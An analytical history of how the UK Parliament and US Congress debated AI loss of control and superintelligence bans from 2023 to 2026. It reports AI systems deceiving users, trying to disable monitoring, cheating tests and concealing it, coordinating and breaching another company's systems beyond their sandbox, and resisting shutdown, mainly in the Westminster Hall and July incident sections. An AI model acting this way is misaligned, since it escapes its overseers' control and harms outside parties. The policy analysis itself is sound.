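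## The UK Parliament from extinction warnings to a proposed ban, 2023 to 2026

On 24 July 2023, the day before Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to a US Senate subcommittee, the House of Lords debated advanced AI. The senators assumed that nobody would pause the technology. Over the next three years, several British parliamentarians called for a halt to at least the development of superintelligence, and in September 2026 one of them introduced a bill to ban it. The government refused to support the ban, but by the end of November the prime minister had told a Commons committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it.

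### Existential risk in 2023

The Commons discussed AI in an adjournment debate on 22 May 2023 and a general debate on 29 June. Between those dates, hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. British members were still quoting it in 2026.

Lord Ravensdale, an engineering consultant who sits in the Lords without a party, opened the July debate. According to Hansard (2023), he thought there had been "much hyperbole" about AI but wanted the House to take even existential risks seriously. He borrowed the economist Martin Weitzman's argument about climate change, that it is worth spending a lot of money now to avoid an unlikely but disastrous outcome. Ravensdale thought the emergence of a superintelligence could be such an outcome.

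He compared it to the arrival of Cortés in 1519, when a few hundred men conquered an Aztec empire of millions. In Congress, Brad Sherman had used the Neanderthals similarly. The Cortés comparison has the same weakness, because the Aztecs never controlled the Spanish and so could not lose control of them.

Ravensdale proposed a public research body that would develop AI and the rules for it together, because he thought the government could not regulate something it did not understand. He pointed out that the computing power ministers planned to have by 2026 would let the whole British state train one model on the scale of GPT-4, four years after OpenAI had done so.

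Baroness Stowell of Beeston, the Conservative chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, spoke next and disagreed about priorities. She did not want "scaremongering about the future" to distract members from present risks and opportunities. The Lords committee on AI had taken the same view in 2018. Her own committee had just begun an inquiry into large language models that would look three years ahead. She suspected that it suited the "big tech bros" that so few people understood what was going on.

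Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Labour defence secretary, called AI "a potentially existential risk". He then questioned the minister, asking who coordinated AI policy across departments and how the government would find out how much AI in weapons the public would tolerate. Both questions were sensible and a minister could answer them, but they had little to do with extinction.

### A call for prohibition in Westminster Hall

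On 10 December 2025 MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where no votes take place. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP and an engineer, opened by saying he would cover "the good, the bad and the potential end of the world". Hansard (2025) shows he spent far longer on the last of these than anyone had in the opening speeches of the 2023 Lords debate.

Mohamed quoted Bengio, Russell and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and gave examples from experiments. In one, a program called Cicero, which Meta had trained to play the board game Diplomacy, learned to form alliances and break them when that helped it win. Mohamed said this "was not a glitch" because the system had discovered that manipulation worked. Lord Reid had described the same kind of fault to the Lords in 2018, but Mohamed added that other models showed the beginnings of "self-preserving strategies",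 which would make them harder to stop. He wanted only an AI bill and perhaps a select committee on AI.

Most of the twelve backbenchers who followed had three minutes each and used them on other subjects. Sarah Russell complained that AI drew female solicitors half dressed, Chris Evans spoke for novelists who had not been paid when companies used their books, and Jim Shannon described fake bank messages. Mark Sewards said he had just shut down "AI Mark", an online copy of himself, because reading its conversations made more work for him than the copy saved.

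Ben Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, was the only speaker to call for a ban. He wanted superintelligence prohibited until people could understand and control it. He said that the testing company Apollo Research had found an OpenAI model deceiving users and trying to disable the mechanisms that monitored it. He also said that the ban would have to be global, with the agreement of the United States and China, and that Britain should bring them together as it had at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in 2023.

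Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, thought it "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to expect hostile states to observe such agreements. Kanishka Narayan, replying for the government, mentioned neither superintelligence nor a ban. He told Lake that Britain was working with its allies to raise security standards and shape norms for the most advanced AI. But a week earlier, in a written answer to another member, Narayan had said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". A reader of the debate alone would underestimate how far the government had already accepted that possibility.

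### The MI5 warning

In an annual lecture in autumn 2025, Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, spoke of "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems". He said these systems might "evade human oversight and control". Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, included the quotation in the question that peers debated on 8 January 2026.

The warning from Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, was useful to Fairfax because it described loss of control and came from a senior official, whereas most earlier warnings had come from scientists and companies. Baroness Harding of Winscombe said that even "the head of MI5 no less" feared the technology could get out of control. But McCallum's sentence, as Fairfax quoted it, referred only to potential future risks and did not mention superintelligence or extinction. Fairfax added those himself, calling superintelligence "the most pressing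 issue facing humanity" and saying that AI systems "simply would not allow us to pull the plug out". He asked the government to recognise a threat of extinction, prevent anyone from developing superintelligence in Britain, and lead the way to an international ban.

Lord Leong, replying for the government, read the MI5 warning more mildly. He said it concerned responsibility rather than "panic or science fiction scenarios" (Hansard, 2026). He accepted that advanced AI had become relevant to national security and repeated the aim of keeping it within human control.

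Baroness Kidron, who also sits without a party, used "control" in a different sense. She said AI would evade human control because people had built systems in which nobody was responsible and nobody could step in, not "because it suddenly becomes clever". She was thinking of a new £240 million defence contract with the American company Palantir. This concern about delegation would remain even if nobody ever built a superintelligence, and a minister could address it by changing how the state buys software.

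### The case for a moratorium

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former Labour minister, used the MI5 quotation again on 26 January when he asked how the government would regulate superintelligence. Three days later he opened a debate of about an hour on an international moratorium. Nine other speakers, most of whom had four minutes each, spoke before the minister (Hansard, 2026).

Hunt argued that companies could not slow down on their own because each expected its rivals to carry on, so governments would have to agree to stop them. He thought governments had a selfish reason to do so, since neither the United States nor China would want to lose control of its military systems. He cited the nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 98 per cent of countries had ratified, as earlier examples of such agreements. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had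 said the week before that he would support a pause if everyone else did too.

Lord Clement-Jones also cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. He said that every country had signed it within two years, but the last countries did not ratify it until 2009. The protocol is still an encouraging example, but it suggests that universal agreement on AI could come too late if superintelligence arrives within a decade.

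Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, explained why a halt might be necessary. He described an AI that improves its own design too quickly for people to intervene, and one that learns to gather resources and "protection from shutdown" because these help it reach its goals. Nick Bostrom had made the same argument in his 2014 book. Strasburger defined a "misaligned" AI as one whose goals "have been changed" so that they no longer match humanity's interests. This definition is too narrow, because a system can be misaligned from the start if its makers choose its goals badly. Still, his speech connected misalignment to loss of control more fully than any other by a British legislator described so far.

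### Objections from people who shared the fear

Several of Hunt's critics agreed with him about the danger. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative former security minister, called a moratorium "highly desirable" but thought it impossible in the short term. She was sure the United States would not regulate AI under President Trump and would probably obstruct anyone who tried. She proposed that researchers should have to tell the government what they were doing, and that companies using AI should report on it and submit to audits.

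Lord Tarassenko had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He wanted ministers to consult on rules for general-purpose AI and on a legal duty for companies to open their models to the institute, which then depended on voluntary agreements for access. He also backed Harding's idea of a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on human embryology in the 1980s. Warnock's commission had proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research when scientists could keep embryos alive for only about two days, so the rule was ready before anyone needed it. Lord Patel thought that moratoriums did not work and that a halt would delay new medicines.

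Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, compared AI with nuclear weapons. He said North Korea had built nuclear weapons even though they need uranium and huge plants that other countries can see, and that superintelligence would need fewer resources and be much easier to hide. He feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build it first if the West restricted itself with a "one-sided moratorium".

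Hunt had not asked for a one-sided moratorium, although Fairfax's call to stop development on British soil came close to one. Markham's stronger point is about detection, and Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park had partly answered it on 8 January. He said that the most advanced AI depended on very large data centres and on chips that very few machines in the world could make. Inspectors could therefore monitor the chip supply and the data centres. This would work as long as the most capable models needed so much equipment. If a small group could one day train a dangerous system cheaply, Markham would be right.

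Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, neither accepted nor rejected a moratorium. She said that one of the AI Security Institute's priorities was to track whether AI could evade human control, and that the government was putting £15 million into research on keeping AI aligned with human values. She then talked about new data centres and the £500 million ministers were investing in British AI companies. She believed that competing successfully in AI would keep Britain "safest of all".

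### Did ministers change their minds?

On 26 January Lloyd said that people disagreed about how to define superintelligence and "whether it is achievable". Hansard (2026) names her as the speaker, and Westminster Brief has a fuller text of the exchange. Eight days later Leong told the House that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Other answers from those weeks suggest that the difference between these two does not reflect a rapid change of mind.

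| Date in 2026 | Minister | On what AI may become | On rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Leong | Some experts believe that AI could match human abilities in general by 2030 | Regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use |
| 26 January | Lloyd | The definition of superintelligence and whether it is achievable are in dispute | The same, with no comment on future legislation |
| 29 January | Lloyd | Nobody can be sure how AI will develop over the next 5, 10 or 20 years | The same, though the government is prepared to take further action |
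| 3 February | Leong | Some experts believe that AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 | Existing regulators, with new laws "where necessary" |

Leong had therefore already used the date of 2030 before Lloyd spoke. On 8 January he applied it to AGI, a slightly weaker prediction than AI that exceeds human capabilities. The stronger wording probably just echoed Baroness Berger's question on 3 February, which asked about AI "which can surpass human capabilities". Hansard (2026) also shows that Leong began by saying there was "considerable debate" about superintelligence, much as Lloyd had. Someone can doubt that superintelligence is achievable and still report that some experts expect it soon.

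Berger, a Labour peer, overstated Leong's answer. She thanked him for "indicating that superintelligent AI is expected to emerge" over the next couple of years, and he did not correct her. Lord Ranger of Northwood then said that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all, and Leong did not dispute that either. When Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick called superintelligence an even greater threat to jobs, Leong answered at greater length and promised training and a new unit on the future of work. In 2023, Senator Blumenthal had also turned from superhuman machines to employment.

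Policy did not change in these weeks. Labour's election manifesto had promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models. Clement-Jones complained on 26 January that the government had not even published a consultation after 18 months, and Lloyd said she could not speculate on future legislation. Leong had taken much the same approach on 22 January, answering a question about the risks of advancing AI by pointing to the government's AI opportunities action plan and to the institute (Hansard, 2026).

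The main disagreement was about regulating AI at the point of use, which means that the medicines regulator deals with AI in hospitals and the data protection regulator with AI that handles personal records. Clement-Jones asked Leong whether this gave developers of general AI "a free pass". Leong replied that AI had many layers, from data to models to uses, and that the government was still working out which of them to regulate. The approach suits problems such as a biased recruitment program, but it does little about a system that escapes from the laboratory during testing, before anyone has started to use it.

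### ControlAI and the speeches it helped to write

In the debate of 29 January, Hunt and Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support. Fairfax had thanked it three weeks earlier for help in preparing his speech, and Ritchie had mentioned "helpful briefings" from its policy advisers. Mohamed thanked two people from another group, PauseAI, and Russell noticed ControlAI's staff in the public gallery. Clement-Jones said that more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties backed ControlAI's campaign to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and require licences for other advanced AI.

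The speeches overlap a good deal. Goldsmith and Clement-Jones both quoted the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, as saying that people understood perhaps 3 per cent of how AI systems worked. Foster and Clement-Jones both said developers grow AI systems rather than build them. On 8 January Baroness Cass told peers she could discard some of her quotations because they had "heard them already". Some of this repetition must come from the news, since Hassabis's remark about a pause was only a week old when Hunt and Foster cited it. But a shared briefing is the most likely explanation for much of the rest.

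This matters most to anyone who counts speeches. If five peers repeat a statistic from the same document, they have not reached the same conclusion independently, so the count measures how well the campaign worked as well as how worried the peers were. A particular phrase is also weaker evidence of a speaker's thinking, because the speaker may not have chosen it.

But ControlAI's help is a poor reason to dismiss what a member says. Legislators have long used other people's material, and on 8 January two peers also drew on material from the Institution of Engineering and Technology. Hunt, Fairfax and Foster chose to ask their question in public, which most members who receive a briefing do not do. They also disclosed the help by thanking ControlAI, whereas most lobbying leaves no trace in Hansard.

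Remarks that a briefing could not have supplied are the best evidence of what members believed. Fairfax said he had worried about the subject since reading a book about it when he was young, and had first spoken on it in his twenties. Cass thought Fairfax's estimate of five years in which to act was too optimistic. Neville-Jones accepted that the danger was real but rejected the proposed remedy. The most striking case is Clement-Jones, who chaired the 2018 Lords committee and distanced its members from Elon Musk's warnings. In January 2026 he said that no method existed to control AI systems smarter than people. He was still optimistic about the technology, and he declared that he advised a law firm on AI policy. Because he had followed the subject for nine years, his change of view is much better evidence than a new member's first speech would be.

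### Sobel's bill and the government's refusal

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which sought to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and abroad. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) linked it and an American bill with the same aim to growing fears about AI escaping human control. According to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill, so the wording shows how ControlAI understood superintelligence and what Sobel was willing to endorse.

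More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill. Stan (2026) reported on 15 September, in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, that the government did not think a ban was the right approach. The letter is stronger evidence than the bill alone because dozens of named people used it to support a specific law. But the signatories are a small fraction of the two Houses, which together have well over a thousand members.

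The bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 13 November. It was a private member's bill, meaning that no minister had introduced it. Very few such bills become law because Parliament gives them so little time. A search found no record that the Commons debated it that day.

Proposals short of a ban had more support. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had questioned Narayan in February, called in September for a comprehensive AI bill and a new oversight system set up by law. According to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026), the committee considered existing legislation unequipped for the risks. Because the committee includes members of both Houses, its finding is better evidence of parliamentary opinion than Sobel's bill, though it was mainly about human rights.

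The government's position was unclear. Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September to ask about it. In a reply dated 23 September, Narayan (2026) denied sending cabinet colleagues a letter about AI regulation the week before, and said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Taken literally, that included the ban it had rejected eight days earlier. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. That disagreement does not appear in the parliamentary record, which contains only the agreed wording.

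### Loss of control in a minister's plans

On 12 October Narayan told the Commons in a written statement that the government had to prepare for "serious incidents" in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, act beyond their instructions. Two parts of the statement went further than anything ministers had offered in January.

Officials were planning how the state should respond when agents cause serious harm. Ministers were also considering how to strengthen a cyber security bill, then in the House of Lords, so that operators of essential services would understand and protect against "loss of control risks". Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, for example, suggested ways to identify and report near misses. Aviation has long used this approach, which would help people learn about failures before one became a disaster.

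So policy had begun to change, though not very far. These passages use the tentative phrases "considering" and "developing our plans". The firmest commitment in the statement was to extend a programme that uses AI to find weaknesses in the government's own software. The programme had dealt with 1,352 weaknesses in 18 departments, but this work protects against hackers more than against a system that disobeys its operators.

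Narayan also said that ministers had spent recent weeks working with AI companies and the US government to "retain" the AI Security Institute's access to new models before their release. The word suggests the access had been in doubt. Tarassenko had asked in January for a consultation on whether the law should guarantee it, but Narayan did not announce one in the statement.

### Was Lake's debate the first?

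Byrne's committee published a report on AI safety, *Guardrails for Growth*, on 18 November. The next day Lake opened a debate in the Commons chamber. He planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence", according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). Several companies had disclosed misbehaviour by their systems, including OpenAI, which had a serious incident in July. Before the debate, Lake said that an engineer who had recently left Anthropic believed superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence within the decade. He wanted Britain to use its coming G20 presidency to seek international rules.

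Lake called the November debate the first on the regulation of advanced AI in the House of Commons chamber. The claim holds only if each term is read narrowly. "Chamber" excludes the Westminster Hall debate in which Lake himself had asked for a prohibition. "Advanced" excludes the general debate of 29 June 2023, which covered AI as a whole. "Commons" excludes the Lords debate of July 2023, which was on a motion about advanced AI and "potential approaches to regulation". Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, also announced on 26 October that Lake would call that evening for binding rules and limits on superintelligence. If that debate went ahead in the chamber, Lake had already held a debate there on the subject before November.

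The claim is therefore true, at most, of the debate's formal subject, because Parliament had been discussing the regulation of advanced AI for more than three years. Lake's October announcement referred to "superintelligent AI", while the November one referred mostly to "runaway machine intelligence", so someone who searches Hansard only for the older term could miss part of the argument.

### The prime minister's four principles

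On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where select committee chairs question the prime minister. Byrne said companies were starting to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop", which created a new risk of loss of control. He asked how the government would respond.

Burnham answered by reading from a letter he had received the day before from the AI Security Institute (2026). The institute said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up their work. It did not know whether AI might eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. It believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the institute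 also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

Fairfax and Strasburger had both warned of self-improving AI in January, but ministers had not taken up the warning. By November the government's own scientists were giving it, and they said that companies had begun the process. Burnham's other reasons were that he had spoken directly to the leading companies, and that more AI-assisted cyber-attacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

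Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published a transcript in which the prime minister says that "humans have to remain in control of this technology". Burnham offered four principles as the start of an international discussion:

- people must control AI at every level
- developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks
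- governments should try to get the greatest benefit from AI while reducing the dangers.

Burnham explained the first by saying that "AI does what we want", and that people must be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene. The head of the government was describing alignment and then control in plain words. His statement is much stronger evidence of official thinking than the answers of January and February, because he said he had taken considerable advice before speaking and No 10 published its own account the same day. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents human control over AI as a principle that all nations should support.

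Burnham hoped to reach an agreement through the G20 during Britain's presidency in 2027, and did not propose a ban or a new law. He credited the term "guardrails" to President Trump, whose government Neville-Jones had expected to obstruct regulation. Byrne said the principles resembled many of those in his committee's report. He asked whether the companies would accept them, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him governments needed to intervene.

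## The US Congress and rogue AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Two US senators defined loss of control over AI in a bill a year before British ministers started planning for it in the autumn of 2026. By September 2026, other members of Congress had proposed a compulsory off switch for AI and a ban on superintelligence. Many of their colleagues still saw AI mainly as an industry in which the United States had to stay ahead of China.

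### A definition with seven clauses

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the Senate's oversight hearings in 2023, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Jason Matheny had suggested the same threshold to the House in 2023. Developers would have to join the programme before releasing such a system. If the department asked, they would also have to hand over the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

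One danger the programme would test for is a "loss-of-control scenario". Its definition has seven clauses joined by "or", so a system that met any one of them would qualify.

| Clause | What the AI system does | Closest concern |
|---|---|---|
| A | Behaves contrary to its designers' or operators' instructions or programming | Malfunction |
| B | Deviates from rules they have established | Malfunction |
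| C | Alters its operating rules or safety limits without permission | Loss of control |
| D | Operates beyond the scope they intended | Malfunction |
| E | Pursues goals different from those they intended | Misalignment |
| F | Subverts oversight or shutdown | Loss of control |
| G | Otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity | Any of these |

Clause F describes loss of control in the strict sense and clause E describes misalignment, so the sponsors had written both ideas into a proposed law. Clause A is much looser. Read literally, it covers a chatbot that answers in English after its operator has told it to use French. This does little harm in this bill, because the definition only determines what officials test for, and developers would pay fines for refusing to take part, not for having an incident.

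The bill also covers "scheming behavior", which means deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding a system's real objectives. It lists scheming and loss of control as "adverse AI incidents" alongside damage to the labour market. Its general definition of AI reflects an older view, describing technology that works towards "human-defined objectives", but clause E is included because a system might pursue other objectives.

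Congress had mentioned AI beyond human capacity in its 2003 nanotechnology law without explaining how to recognise it. Under S. 2938, "artificial superintelligence" is AI that has three characteristics, or that somebody could easily modify to have them:

- it can work by itself, effectively and for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives
- it can match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks
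- it may be able to change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly get round human control.

A system must meet all three conditions, so the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the possibility of losing control. A machine that outperformed people at everything but could not alter itself would not count. The bill would require the Energy Department to tell Congress whether AI might reach superintelligence and, if that seemed likely, to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". It would not forbid anyone to build a superintelligence.

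The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, who had joked about Skynet in 2016. By June 2026 a Republican from Tennessee had joined Blumenthal as a co-sponsor, but the Senate had not debated the bill on the floor, according to *S. 2938*, a page on the bill-tracking site LegisLetter. Its definitions were therefore evidence of what three senators would support. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill, almost certainly this one.

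### American leadership as the usual subject

Members of a House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party also discussed superintelligence in 2025. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said that nobody should release American or Chinese AI "until we know it's safe". He was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require artificial general intelligence "to be aligned with human values". Jill Tokuda of Hawaii told one witness, Mark Beall, that his testimony made clear superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now".

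Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* chose these remarks because they were startling, so they are a poor guide to what the rest of the committee discussed. Krishnamoorthi's proposal is still unusual. Bengio and Russell had explained misalignment to senators in 2023, but Krishnamoorthi wanted to make alignment a legal duty. The phrase "human values" does not specify whose values, a question Sam Altman had raised at the first of the 2023 hearings.

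Other hearings that year covered more familiar subjects. On 10 September a Senate subcommittee on science, manufacturing and competitiveness considered the administration's plan for AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *AI’ve Got a Plan*, 2026). Committees held four more AI hearings in the week of 22 September. At one, a House Judiciary subcommittee discussed whether federal law should override the states' AI laws. According to Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025), a law firm's summary, witnesses on the Republican side said it should, so that states could not stifle innovation, and one suggested a general moratorium on state rules. In the House of Lords four months later, "moratorium" meant a halt to superintelligence, so a search for the word in both countries' records will find both kinds of proposal.

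Concerns ranged more widely at a House roundtable in April 2026, where one member feared that AI would refuse military orders. Such a refusal would resemble loss of control, but if the company that made the system had trained it to refuse certain orders, it would be working as intended. The commander's complaint would then be with the company, and the remedy might be a different contract rather than better alignment.

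In June 2026 a House subcommittee on cybersecurity heard from witnesses including a Google executive and the head of the Frontier Model Forum. The House Homeland Security Committee's press release, *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026), presented the hearing as being about securing networks and keeping the country ahead in new technologies. A press release shows what the majority wanted people to notice and may omit much of what members asked. But within two months the subcommittee's leaders wrote to OpenAI about the safety of its tests.

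### The July incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Chris Painter, the president of METR, gave senators the details that September. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had helped to investigate the incident. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to evaluate their cybersecurity skills. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had also found ways to cheat in their tests and spent days trying to hide this.

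Legislators had worried for years about a possible loss of control over AI. Now they had an example of agents acting against their operators' wishes. OpenAI could not correct the agents until it discovered the breach, which took nearly two weeks, according to the office of Senator Bernie Sanders. Reports of the testimony do not describe the agents preventing OpenAI from shutting them down, so the incident falls short of the worst case that Nick Bostrom and Lord Strasburger had described.

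A week after the disclosure, at a telecommunications hearing of the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), Maria Cantwell said that a model had broken out of its "sandbox", the closed environment in which developers test it. She then turned to biological weapons and added, "But we still need to compete." Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, sent OpenAI a joint letter dated 31 July. Ogles and Ramirez (2026) wrote that "safety, security, and innovation must coexist" and wanted to know more about the limits of guardrails and how companies could make their test environments more secure.

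Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) called the breach a turning point in the history of AI. It was a focusing event, a sudden public incident that draws lawmakers' attention to an issue, but the bills that followed drew on older ideas. Hawley and Blumenthal had defined loss of control ten months before. In March 2026 Sanders had drafted a bill to halt data centre construction until Congress passed safeguards, and its findings cited warnings of "catastrophic consequences" (U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026)). The incident gave these members an audience and an example that their colleagues had seen in the news.

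### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. The printed text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a drafting stamp of 13 July, before the disclosure, so the incident cannot have been the reason for writing it. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) understandably linked the two events.

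The Commerce Department's earlier export control order, issued on 12 June, is a better candidate. It led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline, because officials thought their guardrails were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyber-attacks. In an article arguing for the bill, Lieu called this "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies" and said it offered no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. That is a strong argument for a proper procedure, but it would hold even if no AI ever disobeyed its operators, since the officials were worried about people misusing the models.

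The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to write rules for companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a very expensive AI system and offer it to others. Those companies would have to be able to stop the system running, cut off its users and shut it down, and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the department could order a company to slow the system down or turn it off. The company could appeal, first to the department and then to a federal court, but asking the department to reconsider would not suspend the order.

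Lieu's 2023 bill concerned delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI. By 2026 he was warning that AI systems could "go rogue" or "even resist human intervention" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Moran was less alarmed. He said AI would keep advancing, "and it should", and described the kill switch bill as stewardship.

The loss-of-control scenario in Lieu and Moran's new bill resembles the one in S. 2938, and some of the wording is nearly the same, but the new bill requires that a system pursue a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Subverting a shutdown mechanism is one example. Disobeying an instruction is another, but only where critical infrastructure or something else of high importance is at stake, so a chatbot that ignored a request to answer in French would probably not count. This definition makes misalignment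 central to loss of control. A hospital program that learned to shorten its waiting list by removing patients from it might therefore count as out of control, if it were large enough for the law to cover, even though the managers could switch it off.

The definition also applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults, and developers would have far too many reports to file if they had to report every success. But the Hugging Face breach began in a test, so a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that it was not a reportable incident. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. The sponsors' press release presents the bill as dealing with the Hugging Face incident, but it is hard to be confident that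 it does, because the text was drafted before anyone outside knew about the incident.

Another House bill, *The Frontier Act* (2026), deals with this better. Its text, stamped 22 July, lists "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident. It also lists a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, except in an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior". A model that deceived its developer during an ordinary test of its skills would still be covered.

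Even with a perfect definition, a machine might interfere with attempts to shut it down, which was also the difficulty with the European Parliament's kill switch of 2017. Lieu and Moran's bill counts sabotaging a shutdown as an incident, but its remedy is to order the company to do what its system has just prevented it from doing. The bill would help most where the company could still act but was slow or unwilling to.

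Beall's group, the AI Policy Network, supported the bill, as did ControlAI, which had helped British peers with their speeches. Beall said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and predicted that developers with good controls would win more customers. ControlAI's American director, Connor Leahy, called the bill a great step but said more work was needed on the risk of extinction. Beall supported the bill as a way to speed AI up, while Leahy saw it as a start on restraining it.

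### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, went much further on 3 September by announcing a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Alex Sobel introduced one in the Commons five days later. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

News reports disagree about when the bill was introduced. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives 3 September, but that is too early, because a press release from Sanders's office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the legislation "forthcoming". The Associated Press reported on 23 September that Sanders and Casar were unveiling the bill that day (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie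 Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The later date is more likely, but a search of congress.gov found no entry for the bill that would confirm the date or give a bill number.

The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying a superintelligence, and would make companies pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need the department's approval for each advanced system. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring a command to shut down, and the destruction of any superintelligence anyone had built. American diplomats would seek agreements to stop other countries from building one.

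*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that could either "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks or plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

The first of these is far wider than the definition in S. 2938, which also requires long independent operation and the potential to escape control through self-modification. A system that equals people at many tasks is closer to what most researchers call AGI. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, the ban could have applied to a product already on sale. The sponsors may have wanted that, but in their press release they refer to systems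 that "surpass human intelligence", which suggests they had a more distant technology in mind.

Sanders mostly relied on the companies' own words. Meta had said it would "stop development" of systems it could not make safe, OpenAI had said it would "halt further development", and Anthropic had said it would pause. Sanders argued that none had done anything meaningful to back this up, and that Congress should hold them to it. Casar complained that the most advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". Some of the companies' current employees agreed with them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who worked on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

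### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley opened a Senate investigation of OpenAI in early September. In a letter that drew on recent warnings about existential risk, he called the company's leadership decisions "reckless" and accused it of leaving important details out of its August report on the breach, according to CyberScoop. Sam Altman had until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Altman declined Hawley's invitation to testify. OpenAI replied that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that in recent weeks it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties, for which no transcripts exist.

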